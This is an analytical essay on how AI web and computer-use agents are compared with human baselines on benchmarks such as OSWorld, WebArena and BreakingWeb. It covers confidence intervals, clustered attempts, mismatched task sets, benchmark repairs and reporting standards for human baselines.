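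The untrained agent's flips are concentrated on the oldest version and the fifth. Ishmam and Marino link those on the oldest version to missing tables of contents and oddly placed search boxes, and those on the fifth to pop-up advertisements and search boxes hidden behind icons. They publish nothing similar for people.

Ishmam and Marino take a flip as a sign that the version caused the failure, but luck can cause one too. An agent with a 20.4% chance of solving every goal on every version would have a flip rate of 74.6% after one attempt on each, even if all six versions were identical. Real goals differ in difficulty, so luck probably explains less than that. They could measure how much luck contributes by checking how often their three runs on the same version give different results.

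It is also unclear how they combined those runs to calculate the flip rate, since neither 75.3% nor 63.8% of 103 goals is a whole number.

### How uncertain is a human success rate?

Even when the conditions match, a human success rate is an estimate from a limited number of attempts. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95% of studies. The simplest method works badly near 100%. For 100 successes in 103, it gives an upper limit of 100.3%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

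(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Human baseline | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeWarp, after retries | 100 of 103 | 97.1% | 92–99% |
| OSWorld | 267 of 369 | 72.4% | 68–77% |
| WebArena | 133 of 170 | 78.2% | 71–84% |
| BreakingWeb, normal sites, first attempt | 107 of 140 | 76.4% | 69–83% |
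| BreakingWeb, disturbed sites, first attempt | 93 of 140 | 66.4% | 58–74% |

These intervals are too narrow because they treat every attempt as independent. If one student did 40 tasks and never learned how spreadsheets work, many of those 40 results share a cause. Recruiting a different student could change them all.

A common correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* is roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from who did the task. The first attempts on BreakingWeb's normal sites suggest that *ρ* is about 0.06, although some of that may come from the different tasks each person had.

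Suppose ten students shared OSWorld's 369 tasks and *ρ* was also 0.06. Their results would contain about as much information as 117 independent attempts, and the interval would widen from 68–77% to about 64–80%. The real interval could be wider or narrower, depending on the number of students.

Even this correction is optimistic when there are very few people. BreakingWeb's four main participants solved 60%, 74%, 83% and 89% of their tasks on normal sites at the first attempt. Treating them as a sample of four people gives an interval of 57% to 96%, compared with 69% to 83% if their 140 attempts are treated as independent.

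Repeated runs by an agent create a similar problem. Ishmam and Marino report a 32% success rate for their best agent on encyclopedia goals in the oldest version, with a standard error of five percentage points. That is about the standard error that 93 independent attempts would give, but the agent made three attempts at each of 31 goals. If the three attempts at each goal always had the same result, the standard error would be eight points.

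A confidence interval doesn't account for bias in the method. If retries raised TimeWarp's human success rate from 80% to 97%, the first-attempt rate would be far outside the 92–99% interval.

### BreakingWeb: 519 tasks against 140

On BreakingWeb's disturbed sites, the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 44.5% of the tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin et al.) compares this with a human completion rate of 75.0% on the second attempt, a gap of 30.5 points.

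The agent and human success rates cover different sets of tasks. The agent failed 288 of its 519 runs and succeeded on 231, or 44.5%. No whole number of successes on the 140 tasks people attempted would give that rate.

The two rates also come from different kinds of attempt. Each agent run starts with a new conversation and no memory of earlier tasks, so people's first attempts are the better match:

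| Sites | People, first attempt | People, second attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap on first attempt | Gap on second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.4% | 80.7% | 72.1% | 4.3 points | 8.6 points |
| Disturbed | 66.4% | 75.0% | 44.5% | 21.9 points | 30.5 points |

People remain clearly ahead on the disturbed sites. On the normal sites, the agent's 72.1% is within the interval for people's first attempts, so there may be no real difference.

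Yin and colleagues also report that the disturbances lowered the six text-based agents' success rates by three to five times as much as people's. This ratio uses the human drop of 5.7 points on second attempts. The agents' rates fell by 17.9 to 27.6 points, which is about two to three times the human drop of 10.0 points on first attempts.

The difference in task sets probably affects the comparison less than the choice of which attempt to count. Yin and colleagues found that giving each website, or each type of disturbance, equal weight changed the agents' averages by less than three points. This check does not cover the five difficulty levels.

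A direct comparison would require no new runs, because the agent has already attempted the 140 tasks that people did. Yin and colleagues could report the agent's success rate on only those tasks. Alternatively, they could apply their weights to the human results. If the full benchmark has 20 tasks for a particular website and difficulty level, and four of them have human results, each of those results would count five times.

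The agents also had a limit of 40 actions and a time limit of 10 to 20 minutes, depending on the model. These limits probably made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always ended its runs before reaching them. People produced 47 browser events on a typical first attempt, but each keystroke counts as an event, so this doesn't show that they needed more than 40 actions.

The interface had a much larger effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 44.5% of the tasks on the disturbed sites when it received each page as text, but 13.1% when it received only screenshots. Screenshots are closer to what people see, so they are better for testing whether an agent can use a website as people do, while text is a fair way to test whether an agent can get the work done.

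### Have agents passed people on OSWorld?

Agents' scores on OSWorld-Verified have risen further since July 2026, when *Desktop-Delta Bench* put the best above 85%, compared with 72.36% for people. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives 88.6% for its largest computer-use model, the highest score in its comparison, ahead of 87.6% for Qwen-CUA-Max and 86.0% for Claude Fable 5. The other models' scores come from tests with different procedures, some of which gave partial credit, so small differences between agents mean little.

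The human rate comes from the original 2024 OSWorld benchmark, but the agents worked on a revised version. XLANG Lab, which developed OSWorld, announced the revision in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) and kept the task files in the same place. The reference site systems-analysis.ru describes it as an in-place revision with corrected tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a further 10% of the task instructions changed after an earlier round of repairs. It warns that fixing errors that made tasks harder or impossible can make models seem to improve over time.

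The same repairs can make an agent falsely appear to outperform people. Suppose a benchmark's checker wrongly rejects correct work on ten of its 100 tasks. A person and an agent who can each do 80% of the working tasks both score 72%. The researchers repair the ten tasks and retest the agent, which then scores 80%. If nobody retests people, the agent appears to lead by eight points, although neither's abilities have changed. A repair can also lower scores, for example if the old checker accepted incomplete work.

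Repairs to the benchmark may explain some of the agents' lead, but nobody has published a human success rate on the revised version. People originally failed 102 of the 369 tasks. For their rate to reach 88.6%, about 60 of those failures would have to be due to faults in the benchmark. The 10% of instructions that Epoch AI mentions is about 37 tasks. Even if people had failed all of those and would now pass them, their rate would rise only to 82.4%. The earlier repairs could raise it further.

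The NorthCUA team also left out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account. This hardly affects the comparison, because the human success rate on the other 361 tasks must be between 71.7% and 74.0%.

The best agents therefore probably score higher than the people Xie and colleagues tested, though perhaps by less than the 16-point gap between the published figures. It is less clear that GPT-5.4 did so in March 2026, because its score of 75.0% is within the 68–77% interval for people, even before allowing for the repairs or the small number of students.

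Those students were also new to the software, whereas the NorthCUA models trained on more than 100,000 recorded runs, many in programs that OSWorld also uses, such as LibreOffice, GIMP and VLC.

The NorthCUA agent had a limit of 100 steps per task, but one step can include several actions, so the agent could take more than 100 actions. Xie and colleagues don't state a limit for people.

### A two-point lead on WebArena

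Oyamada and colleagues report that cotomi Act completed 80.4% of WebArena's human subset, compared with 78.2% for people. Using the subset was a sensible choice because it seems to be easier than the full benchmark. Every system in their comparison with both scores did better on it:

| System | All 812 tasks | Human subset |
|---|---|---|
| SteP | 33.5% | 40.8% |
| CUGA | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| OpAgent | 71.6% | 74.9% |
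| cotomi Act, basic | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| cotomi Act, with extra computation | 75.7% | 80.4% |

An agent's score on all 812 tasks therefore looks a few points too low when compared with the human rate. Ishmam and Marino make this comparison between OpenAI's Operator agent, at 58%, and people, at 78%.

The cotomi Act system uses extra computation in two ways. It considers several possible actions at each step and carries out one of them (best-of-*N* action selection), and it divides some long tasks among several agents. Neither gives the system a second try at the whole task or feedback on whether an answer was right, so its score is still comparable with a person's first attempt. That comparison would not hold if the system had completed each task several times and the checker had picked out a success.

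Without the extra computation, cotomi Act scored 76.5%, slightly less than people did. The extra computation raised its score on the 179-task subset by seven tasks, or 3.9 points. On the full benchmark it added only 1.3 points, so some of the gain on the subset may be luck.

The agent's and the students' results were also checked differently. Annotators reviewed every verdict on cotomi Act by hand, but Oyamada and colleagues took the human rate from the original study without a similar review. If the original checker wrongly rejected four of the students' 37 failed attempts and wrongly passed none, the corrected human rate would be 80.6%, just above the agent's.

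Cotomi Act's score of 80.4% is within the interval of 71–84% for people, and below the 88% from Xie and colleagues' retest. This is good evidence that the agent performs about as well as Zhou and colleagues' students did on these tasks, but not that it performs better.

In the latest results on WebArena Verified, the NorthCUA team reports 73.9% for its largest model and 71.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Both scores are below the human rate of 78.2%, but they cover all 812 tasks and come from a revised checker. Without a human rate under that checker, they don't show that people are still ahead.

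### What should researchers report about a baseline?

Readers can check these conditions only if researchers publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed the standard with 23 experts and expect much of it to apply to other kinds of AI evaluation.

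To meet the standard's minimum level, researchers must state how many people took part, their qualifications, their results, how much time they had, and what resources they could use. For full credit, they must also describe recruitment, uncertainty, differences from the AI's test, incentives, and the time people spent on a typical question.

TimeWarp and BreakingWeb compare as follows:

| Item | TimeWarp | BreakingWeb |
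|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Not stated | Four, plus four who repeated some tasks |
| Qualifications | Not stated | Research collaborators, skills not described |
| Recruitment | Not stated | Collaborators, on sites they had not designed |
| Human results | Final rates only | Rates for each attempt and person |
| Uncertainty | None given | Intervals for some comparisons, not the overall rates |
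| Differences from the agents' test | Two stages, but no size for the retry set | 140 tasks instead of 519, two attempts |
| Time allowed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Incentives | Not stated | Pay as research assistants |
| Time spent | Not stated | Median for each type of attempt |

McCaslin and colleagues warn that small samples make human baselines noisy, and recommend calculating in advance how many people a study needs. They also point out that people may do badly if they have too little time or motivation. An artificially low human score makes the AI look more dangerous in a weapons test, and in a web benchmark it makes an agent look closer to human level than it is.

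A fully reported baseline can still be a poor one. A study could earn full credit for accurately describing three poorly motivated participants, but readers would at least know how much weight to give the result.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for written questions, so it does not specifically cover retries or changes to a website. For interactive benchmarks, researchers would also need to state how many attempts people made at each task, how the retried tasks were chosen, how several attempts were combined into one result, and what participants learned about their earlier answers. They would also need to name the release of the tasks and checker. For OSWorld, a date would largely identify the release, because the revised tasks replaced the old ones in the same place.
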